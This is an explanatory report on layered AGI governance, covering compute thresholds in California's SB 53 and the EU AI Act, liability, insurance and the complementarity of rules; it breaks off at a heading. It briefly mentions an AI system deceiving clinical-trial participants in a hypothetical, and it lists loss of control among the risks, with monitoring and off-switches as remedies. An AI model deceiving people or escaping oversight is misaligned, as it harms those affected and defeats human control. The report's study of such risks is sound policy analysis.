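# Layered AGI governance: whether company rules, national laws and regional laws complement each other

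## What AGI governance covers and who makes the rules

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. AGI governance is the set of rules, institutions and practices that companies and public authorities use to try to influence how people build and use such systems. No single authority is in charge of it. AI companies write their own safety rules, US states and national governments pass laws, the European Union regulates a market of 27 countries, and international bodies try to coordinate these rules. Few of the rules mention AGI. Most apply to "frontier" or "general-purpose" AI models, which already exist, and would apply to AGI only if it came from the same kind of development.

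### What AGI means

METR's *AGI*, a primer from a group that evaluates AI systems, traces the term to a 1997 paper on international security, which used it for machines that could stand in for human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Hardly anyone noticed the term then. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese essay on the term, says a group of researchers arrived at it independently a few years later, when Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested it for a book title.

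Definitions have multiplied since. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes AGI as a hypothetical system at least as good as people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", under which ChatGPT already counted as emerging AGI. Other definitions in the METR primer use economic thresholds, either $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. A model that did every office job superbly but sold poorly could therefore be AGI by the experts' definition but not by the profit threshold.

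These differences became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level idea. The agreement had once contained a clause that AGI would trigger, but the two companies replaced it with a fixed term of years.

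AGI is hard to define partly because "general" and "intelligent" measure different things. A pocket calculator beats any person at one task, while the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, could attempt almost anything but did much of it poorly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, counts those early models as AGI because they were general. Joscha Bach, another researcher in the article, does not count even today's models, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from far less text and with far less computing power. Using "human-level" as the standard does not settle the matter either. *The Relativity of AGI*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, objects that people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed on which tasks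 to count or how to combine the scores. It concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

Commercial interest adds to the confusion over definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the leading developers fit their working definitions to their own product plans and accounts of risk. This plausibly explains some of the disagreement but not all of it, because the same paper cites a survey from two decades ago, well before companies sold today's chatbots, that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that much of the apparent dispute about when AGI will arrive also reflects different definitions,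 so two forecasters whose dates are years apart may expect much the same machines.

### Why laws regulate frontier and general-purpose models

A legislature can use a vague term when little depends on its exact meaning. The US defence act for fiscal 2026 does this in a section reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). In that section, Congress ordered the Department of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. Because the committee's work is to study, plan and report, no company has to know whether its model counts as AGI.

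A law that puts duties on companies needs a threshold for when those duties apply, and lawmakers have mostly based it on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For example, 10^26 FLOPs is 100 trillion trillion of these steps.

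California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets all three criteria fairly well. Before training, a developer knows roughly how many chips it will run and for how long, but not whether the resulting model will match people at most intellectual tasks. Testing the model afterwards may not settle that question either. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles with the standard testing software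 and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps.

The European Union's AI Act starts from the wider category of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate language, or images or video from text, though exceptions are possible in both directions. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Commission links to the most advanced models at any given time. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model is in this category once its training passes 10^25 FLOPs. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOPs would face the heavier European duties but fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

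Compute measures how much calculation went into training a model, which is only an indirect guide to what the model can do. If engineers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculation, a fixed compute threshold will not cover it. The EU has more ways to correct for this than California. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and it must amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. In California, the department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, which acknowledged in the act's findings that models behind the frontier might one day need separate legislation. AGI would thus come under either law through its compute or, in Europe, through its capabilities or impact. No present threshold determines whether duties written for today's models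 would be enough for AGI.

### Who makes the rules

A governance mechanism is any rule, body or practice meant to shape how people build or use AI, such as a law, an audit, a liability rule or a company policy. A layer is the set of mechanisms that one kind of rule-maker runs. The five kinds are companies, US states, national governments, regional unions and international bodies.

Companies come first because they hold the models. Their authority rests on ownership and contract. A developer can decline to release a model it owns, and it can set conditions for staff and customers who work with it. Developers typically set out their rules in a safety framework, a document that states which severe risks they test for, what level of risk prompts them to act, and what they then do. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework binds only the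 company that wrote it, and the company can rewrite it unless a law prevents that.

US states make rules by passing statutes. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state can seek civil penalties if they do not. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

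National governments also act by statute, and they can regulate themselves as well as industry. The steering committee in the US defence act is an example of government regulating itself. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and it places no duty on developers. China's interim measures on generative AI regulate industry by putting companies that offer such services to the Chinese public under government oversight.

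The European Union is a regional authority whose power to legislate comes from treaties among its member states. Its AI Act is a regulation. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation applies without any further national law and binds private companies as well as governments (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*). A developer in San Francisco that offers its model on the European market has to comply.

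International bodies usually have no such reach. They depend on states to consent to treaties, or to recommendations that carry only political weight. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the EU had signed it, but Golpayegani and colleagues note that none had ratified it as of March 2026, so it did not yet bind anyone. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, are a non-binding recommendation supported by all 38 members and eight other states.

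This list omits chip suppliers, standard-setting organisations, civil society and the media, which *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, also counts among those who shape the technology. They exert much of their influence through the five layers. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. No rule-maker has final authority over all the others. Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, calls this polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision have overlapping responsibilities.

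### Binding or voluntary, before harm or after it

A rule is binding when the law obliges someone to follow it, normally with a court or an agency able to enforce it. A voluntary rule relies on the promise of whoever adopted it, and on the damage that breaking the promise would do to their reputation or business. Lawyers call binding rules hard law and voluntary rules soft law.

Voluntary and binding rules overlap. Under California's SB 53, a large developer chooses much of what goes into its framework, but the state can penalise it for not following that framework. In Europe, providers can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the duties behind the code are compulsory, and a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but they matter in practice because the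 Commission will base its enforcement on them. Binding rules, in turn, may not be strictly enforced. Gasser cites a study of China's generative AI rules that found a wide gap between the strict text and the government's willingness to apply it.

Rules also differ in when they apply. Testing and licensing rules require a developer to examine a model, or get an authority's permission, before releasing it. Liability rules make whoever caused harm pay for it afterwards. Penalties are also imposed after a breach, although the prospect of liability or a penalty may make a company more careful beforehand.

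SB 53 imposes duties at several stages. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or at the moment of release. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These duties don't amount to a licence, because the company may go ahead once it has disclosed its assessment. The penalties are for violations of the act, so California can pursue a developer that publishes no framework even if its model never hurts anyone. A developer that followed every procedure and still caused a disaster would have to answer for it under other law, such as ordinary liability. That may be inadequate in the worst cases, since a judgment after the event could compensate for only part of the harm. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk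 of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

### From promises to statutes

Most of this arrangement is recent. In 2023 leading AI companies gave the US government voluntary commitments on managing risk, and that November governments held the first of a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in England. Another followed in Seoul in May 2024. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, on August 2, 2025. Independent experts had submitted the Code of Practice to the Commission three weeks earlier, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. California enacted its own AI safety law in September 2025. Its legislature found that companies' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient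 enough to protect the public, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate promises into enforceable public accountability. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026.

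A large developer that sells in both California and Europe now works under its own framework, a state statute and an EU regulation, with international principles in the background. Different rule-makers wrote these at different times and for different reasons, and nobody designed them as a set. One rule may catch what another misses, or make another easier to enforce. But the developer may also describe the same tests to several offices while all of them miss the same danger.

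## When two governance mechanisms complement each other

Two governance mechanisms are complements when each does more good in the presence of the other. To state this exactly, let V be the value of a set of mechanisms, meaning the harm they prevent minus what they cost. Mechanisms A and B are complements if

V(A,B) − V(B) > V(A) − V(none)

The left side is what A adds when B is already in force, and the right side is what A adds on its own. If the left side is smaller, A and B are substitutes. If the two sides are equal, the mechanisms are independent and their values add up. Swapping A and B gives the same condition, so it doesn't matter which mechanism is called A.

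Substitutes can still be worth having together. Adding A to B is worthwhile whenever V(A,B) is greater than V(B), even if A adds much less than it would alone. Some pairs fail even this easier test. If V(A,B) is lower than V(B), A undermines B.

### Coverage, backup and enabling

People use the word "complementary" for at least three relations, and only one of them satisfies the inequality.

Two mechanisms provide coverage when they deal with different risks or different stages. For example, a rule on protecting a model's files from theft and a rule on labelling AI-generated video hardly affect each other. If the first prevents 30 units of harm and the second prevents 20, together they prevent about 50. Having both is sensible, even though neither makes the other work better.

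Two mechanisms back each other up when they address the same risk, as when a developer and a government evaluator both test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. The second test helps only when the first misses something, so it adds less than it would as the only test. The two tests are therefore substitutes in the strict sense, even where the danger is great enough to justify paying for both.

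Enabling is the relation in which one mechanism makes another more effective, and it alone produces strict complements. Take a rule with a fine for breaking it. The penalty a company expects is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine:

| | Fine of 100 | Fine of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of detection | 10 | 20 |
| 50% chance of detection | 50 | 100 |
| Added by better detection | 40 | 80 |

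Better detection, which a duty to report incidents might bring, adds twice as much when the fine is twice as high.

The expected penalty matters only insofar as it affects whether the company breaks the rule. Suppose a violation would earn the company 60. Neither better detection alone (an expected penalty of 50) nor the higher fine alone (20) would deter it, but the two together (100) would, so they are complements. If the violation would earn only 15, either change would be enough, so they are substitutes. If it would earn 150, even both together would not deter the company. A company close to building AGI might gain far more from a shortcut than developers do today, so a pair of rules that works now could be too weak then.

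One mechanism can also enable another without fines. Britain's Environment Agency gives the example of a tough standard that works less well if nobody tells the affected businesses about it or helps them comply. Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Designing Smart Regulation*, describe a stronger case from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the American industry set up its own body to raise safety at its plants. It used education, peer pressure and shaming, but some operators ignored all of these. After five years, the body turned to the government regulator, which could impose criminal penalties and close a plant. The regulator's powers made the industry body's persuasion more effective, and the regulator could leave most of the persuading to that body.

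### Liability and safety regulation

Economists have studied in detail how liability for harm already done relates to safety regulation that sets a level of care beforehand. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) showed why a society might want both. Economists had long treated the two as alternatives and recommended whichever cost less to run.

Each company in Shavell's model can spend money on care, which makes an accident less likely. If a company spends x, the chance of an accident is p(x), and an accident would do harm h. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the total cost to everyone. Companies that could do more harm should therefore spend more.

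Under liability alone, a company compares its spending with what it expects to pay, which may be much less than the harm. Victims sue with probability q, and the company cannot pay more than its assets, y, so it minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. Suppose an accident would do 1,000 of harm, the company has assets of 100, and victims have a 50% chance of suing. The company then expects to pay 0.5 × 100 = 50 if an accident happens, or 5% of the harm. If victims were certain to sue, that would rise only to 10%. If the harm doubled to 2,000 and the chance of a suit were still 50%, the company would still expect to pay 50.

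A company must meet a regulatory standard however little it owns, but the regulator does not know how much harm each company could do. It knows only the range of possible harms and how common each is, so it sets one standard, suited to the average company. That standard makes the least dangerous companies spend too much on care and may let the most dangerous spend too little.

When regulation and liability are both in force, each company takes the higher of two levels of care: the legal minimum or the level that its potential liability makes worthwhile. Because liability pushes the more dangerous companies above the minimum, the regulator can lower it and let the safer ones spend less on care. In Shavell's numerical example, possible harms run from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard without liability requires $86.12 of care. If companies have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of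 being sued, the best standard with liability falls to $70, and it affects only the few companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If they have $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard stays at $86.12. Liability then changes no company's behaviour, so using both has no advantage over regulation alone.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, credit Shavell with showing that liability and safety regulation can complement each other, meaning that using both can be better than using either alone. By the stricter definition, the policies in Shavell's model are substitutes, because neither makes the other more effective. Suppose that, without regulation, fear of liability would lead a company to spend $80 on care. If a standard already requires it to spend $70, liability adds only $10. Using both policies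 still does better because each works on companies that the other handles badly.

The benefit also depends on companies remaining liable for harm even when they meet the regulatory standard, which Shavell notes is the general principle. If a law exempted AI developers from liability once they complied with a safety standard, it would remove their financial reason to do more than the standard requires.

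Kolstad and colleagues study legal uncertainty, leaving aside bankruptcy and the chance of escaping suit. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. With a new technology (their example is genetic engineering), the company cannot know beforehand how much care the court will require. Extra care then both reduces the harm for which the company might have to pay and improves the chance that the court will find it careful enough.

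Together, these two effects can lead a company to take too little care or too much. Suppose a safeguard costs 60 and would reduce expected harm by 100, so it is worth having. A company that sees a 50% chance of losing in court counts only 50 of that reduction. If the safeguard also improves its position in court by 5, the total benefit is 55, and the company doesn't install it. If the improvement is worth 20, the total is 70, and the company does. When the uncertainty is very wide, no single safeguard changes the company's chances in court by much, so the company is more likely to take too little care. A safety standard can make up the shortfall, and Kolstad and colleagues find that it should again be lower than a standard used alone.

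Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects to both models. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, regulation alone could achieve the best result, so liability is unnecessary. In Shavell's model, joint use helps only because courts keep making a mistake they could correct. For example, if victims sue half the time, a court could double the damages. Schmitz shows that if courts correct damages in this way and all companies have equal wealth, using both policies is never better than using the right one alone.

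Differences in wealth restore the case for using both liability and a safety standard. Companies with few assets have little to lose from a lawsuit, so the standard controls their behaviour, while richer companies respond to liability and do more than the standard requires. This fits AI fairly well, since developers range from small startups to some of the richest companies in the world. It also suggests a possible weakness in present law, because California's SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers with high revenue, whereas Schmitz's standard matters most for companies with few assets. California's choice makes sense as long as dangerous models are so expensive that only rich companies can build them. Schmitz assumes no such link between wealth and harm. If AGI became cheap to build, a small company could do enormous harm with little to lose in court and no duty under SB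 53 to publish a framework.

A later article, *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (2019), comes closer to strict complementarity. It considers victims who can affect their own exposure to a risk and whom money can only partly compensate because they die or are seriously injured. In such cases, a safety standard can enable courts to apply a higher and more efficient standard of negligence, so regulation improves liability itself.

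### Harm larger than a developer's assets

Liability is a weaker deterrent when a catastrophe would cost more than the company responsible could pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the net assets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. Liability would still give these companies a strong reason to prevent a disaster at SB 53's $1 billion threshold, because any of them could pay for it, but none could pay for a disaster that cost several trillion dollars.

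Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once damages exceed everything a company owns and any plausible insurance, the company has no financial reason to avoid even greater harm. In Shavell's model, adding liability to regulation then brings no benefit. A government that relies on lawsuits to make up for weak regulation would therefore have almost no backup for the largest harms.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance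 of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

Weil acknowledges serious obstacles. American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the actual harm. This example would require 200 times. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates before a failure has revealed anything about the system. This reasonably answers the claim that regulation would be easier, but it does not make the jury's estimate reliable. If the jury chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million.

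The essay is a reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil and the three disagree largely about who knows enough to choose the safeguards. Weil thinks developers understand their models better than an agency could. A regulator can require only known safety methods, but Weil thinks strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, would push developers to look for new ones.

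Weil's proposal depends on near misses, because courts can impose punitive damages before a catastrophe only if a lesser failure has already led to a lawsuit. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists other problems that lawsuits handle badly. Companies do too little safety research because competitors can use the results for free. Election interference rarely leads to a successful claim, a foreign developer may have no assets that a court can seize, and officials respond more to politics than to damages. Even if liability were the main mechanism, governments would need others to cover these gaps.

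### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make up for some of what liability lacks, because an insurer that would have to pay for an accident has its own reason to prevent one. But insurance also gives the customer less reason to be careful, an effect called moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that the first effect is stronger only if customers already take too little care, for instance because they lack assets or have overconfident founders. Insurers must also do enough to correct this, such as by inspecting customers, refusing those who ignore safety practices, or charging riskier customers more.

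Compulsory liability insurance can give a company with few assets a reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. Suppose a developer with assets of 100 has a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000 of harm, and would certainly be sued. Without insurance, it expects to lose only 1 a year, because it can lose no more than its assets. Better testing would cost 3 a year and halve the risk, but it would save the developer only 0.5, so the developer won't pay for it. Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure the full 1,000. A fair premium is 10 a year, which falls to 5 if the insurer can see that the testing halves the risk. The developer then saves 5 by spending 3. Liability and compulsory insurance are strict complements here, because the insurance has nothing to cover without liability, and liability has little effect on this developer without the insurance.

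The example assumes that the insurer can judge the developer's safety. Trout's best model for this is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on the results. Studies of environmental insurance suggest that it can reduce catastrophic spills and leaks but has sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse.

Clear liability matters because a liability insurer can save money either by helping customers cause less harm or by helping them avoid paying for it. Trout cites research on cyber insurance, which covers losses from computer break-ins, where insurers helped customers by hiring lawyers who buried damaging information. Vaguer law makes good lawyers more valuable relative to good engineers. Under negligence rules, courts often judge care by what is normal in the industry, so an insurer that covers a whole industry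 may prefer to keep the normal level of care low. Trout therefore favours clear and strict liability. Insurers also need stable law, since they cannot price claims whose legal basis keeps changing.

Insurance also has limits. Trout estimates that the most a single company can insure commercially is about $20 billion, which is 2% of Weil's trillion-dollar catastrophe. No commercial insurer can cover human extinction. Ordinary policies also exclude many of the largest dangers, including war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. They could not buy it from insurers they own, because such an insurer would do little to correct its parent's judgment. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer that much, the developers would have to form a shared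 insurer, or the government would force the insurance industry to create one. Trout hopes that preventing smaller catastrophes would also make an existential one less likely. That is plausible if both have the same causes, but an insurer has no financial reason to work on dangers that are unique to existential catastrophes.

### Pairs that help and pairs that undermine each other

Environmental policy has its own literature on which policy instruments to pair. *Designing Smart Regulation* divides pairs into those that are inherently complementary, those that are inherently counterproductive, and those whose effect depends on context. The paper is a shortened version of the last chapter of *Smart Regulation*, a 1998 book that Gunningham wrote with Peter Grabosky.

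In this scheme, a legal minimum and voluntary efforts to exceed it are inherently complementary. The example given is an American programme that encouraged companies to release fewer toxic chemicals than the law allowed. The law stopped other companies from taking advantage of the volunteers' restraint by polluting more. An AI equivalent would be a law that requires all frontier developers to test for a few known dangers, combined with company safety frameworks that cover additional ones. The benefit disappears if the frameworks only repeat the law. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) call that duplicative at best in *Smart regulation*, a later restatement of the scheme.

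Combining a tax on pollution with detailed rules on how to reduce it is counterproductive. The tax is meant to let each company find the cheapest solution, and the rules take that choice away. The same could happen in AI if developers paid an insurance premium that accurately reflected their risk and a law also required one particular safeguard. A developer with a cheaper and equally safe method would still have to install the required one.

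The 2017 restatement also counts legal liability as an economic instrument, like a tax, which seems to conflict with Shavell's case for combining liability with regulation. The two are consistent because Shavell's argument for a regulatory standard assumes that liability makes companies pay too little for the harm they cause. If they paid for all of it, he too would set the standard at zero. Detailed rules are wasteful when companies already face an accurate price for risk, but for the worst AI harms that price is far too low, so the rules are useful.

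Whether incident reporting and liability complement each other depends on how courts may use the reports and on the penalty for concealment. Reports of near misses could supply the evidence needed to award the punitive damages Weil proposes. But if victims can use every report against the company that filed it, managers have a reason not to investigate too closely.

Governments can sometimes make two incompatible instruments work together by using one first and holding the other in reserve. Australia let industry phase out certain ozone-depleting chemicals voluntarily, under a law that would automatically impose tradable quotas if companies missed their targets. Gunningham and Sinclair concede that governments have often liked the idea of combining instruments but put less effort into choosing ones that fit together, and they describe the usual result as a "grab bag" of tools.

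### What the models assume and AGI may change

All of this theory comes from the study of ordinary industrial risks. The liability models measure harm in money and depend on a court to award damages. Weil notes that an AI catastrophe could stop the legal system from functioning. If that happens and the victims are dead, a larger fine or a clearer liability rule has no effect afterwards, and the prospect of either does little to deter anyone beforehand.

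In these models, at least one side also understands the risk. In Shavell's basic version, each company knows how much harm it could do, and in an extended version, the regulator knows something about the danger that companies do not. The second case could apply to AI if a government had secret intelligence about biological weapons. With AGI, perhaps neither side would know enough. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so no regulator could write rules that guaranteed safety, short of a global ban on models above a certain level. Developers could not simply spend the right amount on precautions either.

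In the models, each company's accidents also result only from its own decisions, whereas real AI developers influence one another through competition. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes an AI model's inner workings, which helps its rivals catch up and leads a third company to rush out something dangerous. No court would hold the first company responsible, although its decision contributed to the harm.

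Finally, many of these mechanisms depend on repeated events. Courts clarify what counts as negligence by deciding cases, and insurers usually set prices from records of past losses. Trout finds that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they recognise the danger, but that unrecognised dangers, such as terrorism on the scale of September 11, 2001, have ruined them. Holding a tougher instrument in reserve also works only if there is time to see the gentler one fail. Where the damage could be catastrophic or irreversible, Gunningham and Sinclair advise governments to apply several instruments at once. That advice suits AGI, but it rules out their remedy for clashing instruments, which is to introduce them one after the other. Governments would have to find and remove the clashes before the first serious accident.

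## The argument for combining mechanisms, premise by premise

Two mechanisms can strengthen or weaken each other, but the case for layering is about all the mechanisms in force at once. Stated in full, it has five premises:

1. The problem of governing AGI has separable parts.
2. No single mechanism handles all of them.
3. The available mechanisms together do.
4. Combining the mechanisms does not weaken them by more than it adds.
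5. When a case crosses from one mechanism to another, someone has the information and the duty to act.

The conclusion is that layering is better than relying on one mechanism. In the notation used above for pairs, V(all mechanisms) is greater than V(the best single one). This claim is modest. It would be true if the best single mechanism prevented 40% of the expected harm and all of them together prevented 45%, even though most of the harm would still happen. The conclusion can hold even if premise 3 is false, because mechanisms that together handle four parts of the problem are still better than one that handles two, but the stronger claim that layering is enough requires premise 3.

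### Separate problems and a shared race

The table divides the problem into six parts and lists some of the mechanisms aimed at each.

| Part | What goes wrong | Mechanisms aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone uses a model for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons | Customer identity checks, output filters, criminal law |
| Loss of control | An AI system pursues unintended goals and people cannot stop it | Testing before release, monitoring of the system's reasoning, limits on its tools, off-switches |
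| Theft of models | Spies or criminals copy a model and remove its safeguards | Security rules in safety frameworks, protected hardware |
| Racing between developers | Each developer cuts safety work for fear of falling behind | Legal minimum standards, liability, international agreements |
| Concentration of power | A few companies or governments gain control that nobody can check | Competition law, constitutional limits, public oversight |
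| Sharing of benefits | AGI makes its owners rich and leaves others worse off | Taxes, social insurance, wider access to computing power |

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Their list treats concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits as one risk, and they concede that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits two of their categories. Experts can rate two risks separately even if both have the same cause, so the ratings don't show whether a government can reduce one part of the problem without first solving the others, which is what matters for premise 1.

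The main reason to doubt this is that racing makes most of the other parts worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a single contest between the United States and China could leave the loser at the winner's mercy, start a war, or end with humans losing control of AI. They expect such a contest to weaken both safety practices and the rules about them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this happens among companies. One company tests less to release sooner, and its rivals do the same to keep up. All of them end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same position in the race. If so, racing would weaken the mechanisms for misuse, theft and loss of control all at once, and none of those mechanisms addresses racing.

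*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their general attitude to risk alone did not explain these choices. A game is very different from a company with lawyers and a reputation, but the result suggests that a developer's caution may depend on whether it is winning.

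The best reply is that competition does much of its damage through particular decisions, which mechanisms can target without ending the race. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists evaluation, safety margins and the timing of release among the things competition may affect, and adds that liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can counteract this pressure. If a law makes every developer in a market spend two months on testing, none of them falls behind the others by testing. The experts in the survey also seem to think that the risk from racing can be reduced. On average they put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at about 17% if nobody adds measures specific to AI, and at 7% if companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. For concentration of power the chance fell only from 18% to 11%. A catastrophe meant, for example, more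 than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

This reply works much better for developers under the same law than for rivals in different countries. An American testing requirement does not slow a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in America. Premise 1 is therefore true only in a weak form. The parts are distinct enough to need different mechanisms, but racing affects how well every mechanism works. Progress on one part can also make another worse. If governments allow only a few well-guarded companies to hold the strongest models, theft and misuse become harder, but power becomes more concentrated.

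### Twenty mechanisms in four settings

The most detailed evidence on premises 2 and 3 concerns inference, which means running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a model can gain ability during inference by doing more calculation for each answer. An ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might then need only 10^24, which is below both the Californian and the European compute thresholds.

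Ansari examined twenty mechanisms that could apply at inference. Six monitor what a model is doing, for example by recording how much each customer uses it. Seven verify that such records are true, and seven enforce limits, such as by filtering answers or shutting a system down. Ansari rated each mechanism on how close it is to practical use and how well it stands up to different adversaries, then classified the role it could play in four settings that differ in who has authority. A "lever" is central to what that authority can do, while a "supporting" mechanism only helps. An "irrelevant" one has no useful regulatory purpose there, and a "blocked" one needs something the setting cannot provide.

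| Who has authority | Lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Several governments acting together | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Companies regulating themselves | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

No mechanism was a lever in all four settings. Restricting the countries in which a model may run was a lever in three, the most of any mechanism. Six mechanisms were levers in none. Four of these are not yet available as products, including cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. The other two, records of the computation used for reasoning and logs of the sources a model consulted, provide useful information but give no one a way to intervene.

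These results support premise 2 only indirectly, because the four settings differ in who is in charge, whereas premise 2 is about different dangers. A mechanism could be unsuitable for some authorities and still handle every danger for another. The mechanisms themselves provide better support, because none of the twenty would share the benefits of AGI or stop its owner from becoming too powerful. The nearest thing to a counterexample is an enforced global ban on building AGI, which would prevent its misuse, theft and escape. But a ban would also give up the benefits, and enforcing it would require monitoring, inspections and penalties, which are separate mechanisms.

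On premise 3, the ratings show how much each authority adds. Fourteen of the twenty mechanisms are levers in at least one setting, and ten of those are available to cloud platforms. A single government has seven levers, all among those ten, so national law adds no new ones. It can still oblige platforms to use controls that they might otherwise drop, so its contribution is backup and enabling rather than coverage. Agreement among governments adds three levers, because a shared authority can check evidence from several countries. Company self-regulation adds one, which is letting people inspect a model's written reasoning. These counts depend on one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings for practical readiness and agreed exactly on five, but nobody independently checked the ratings for the four settings.

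### Coverage on paper and performance

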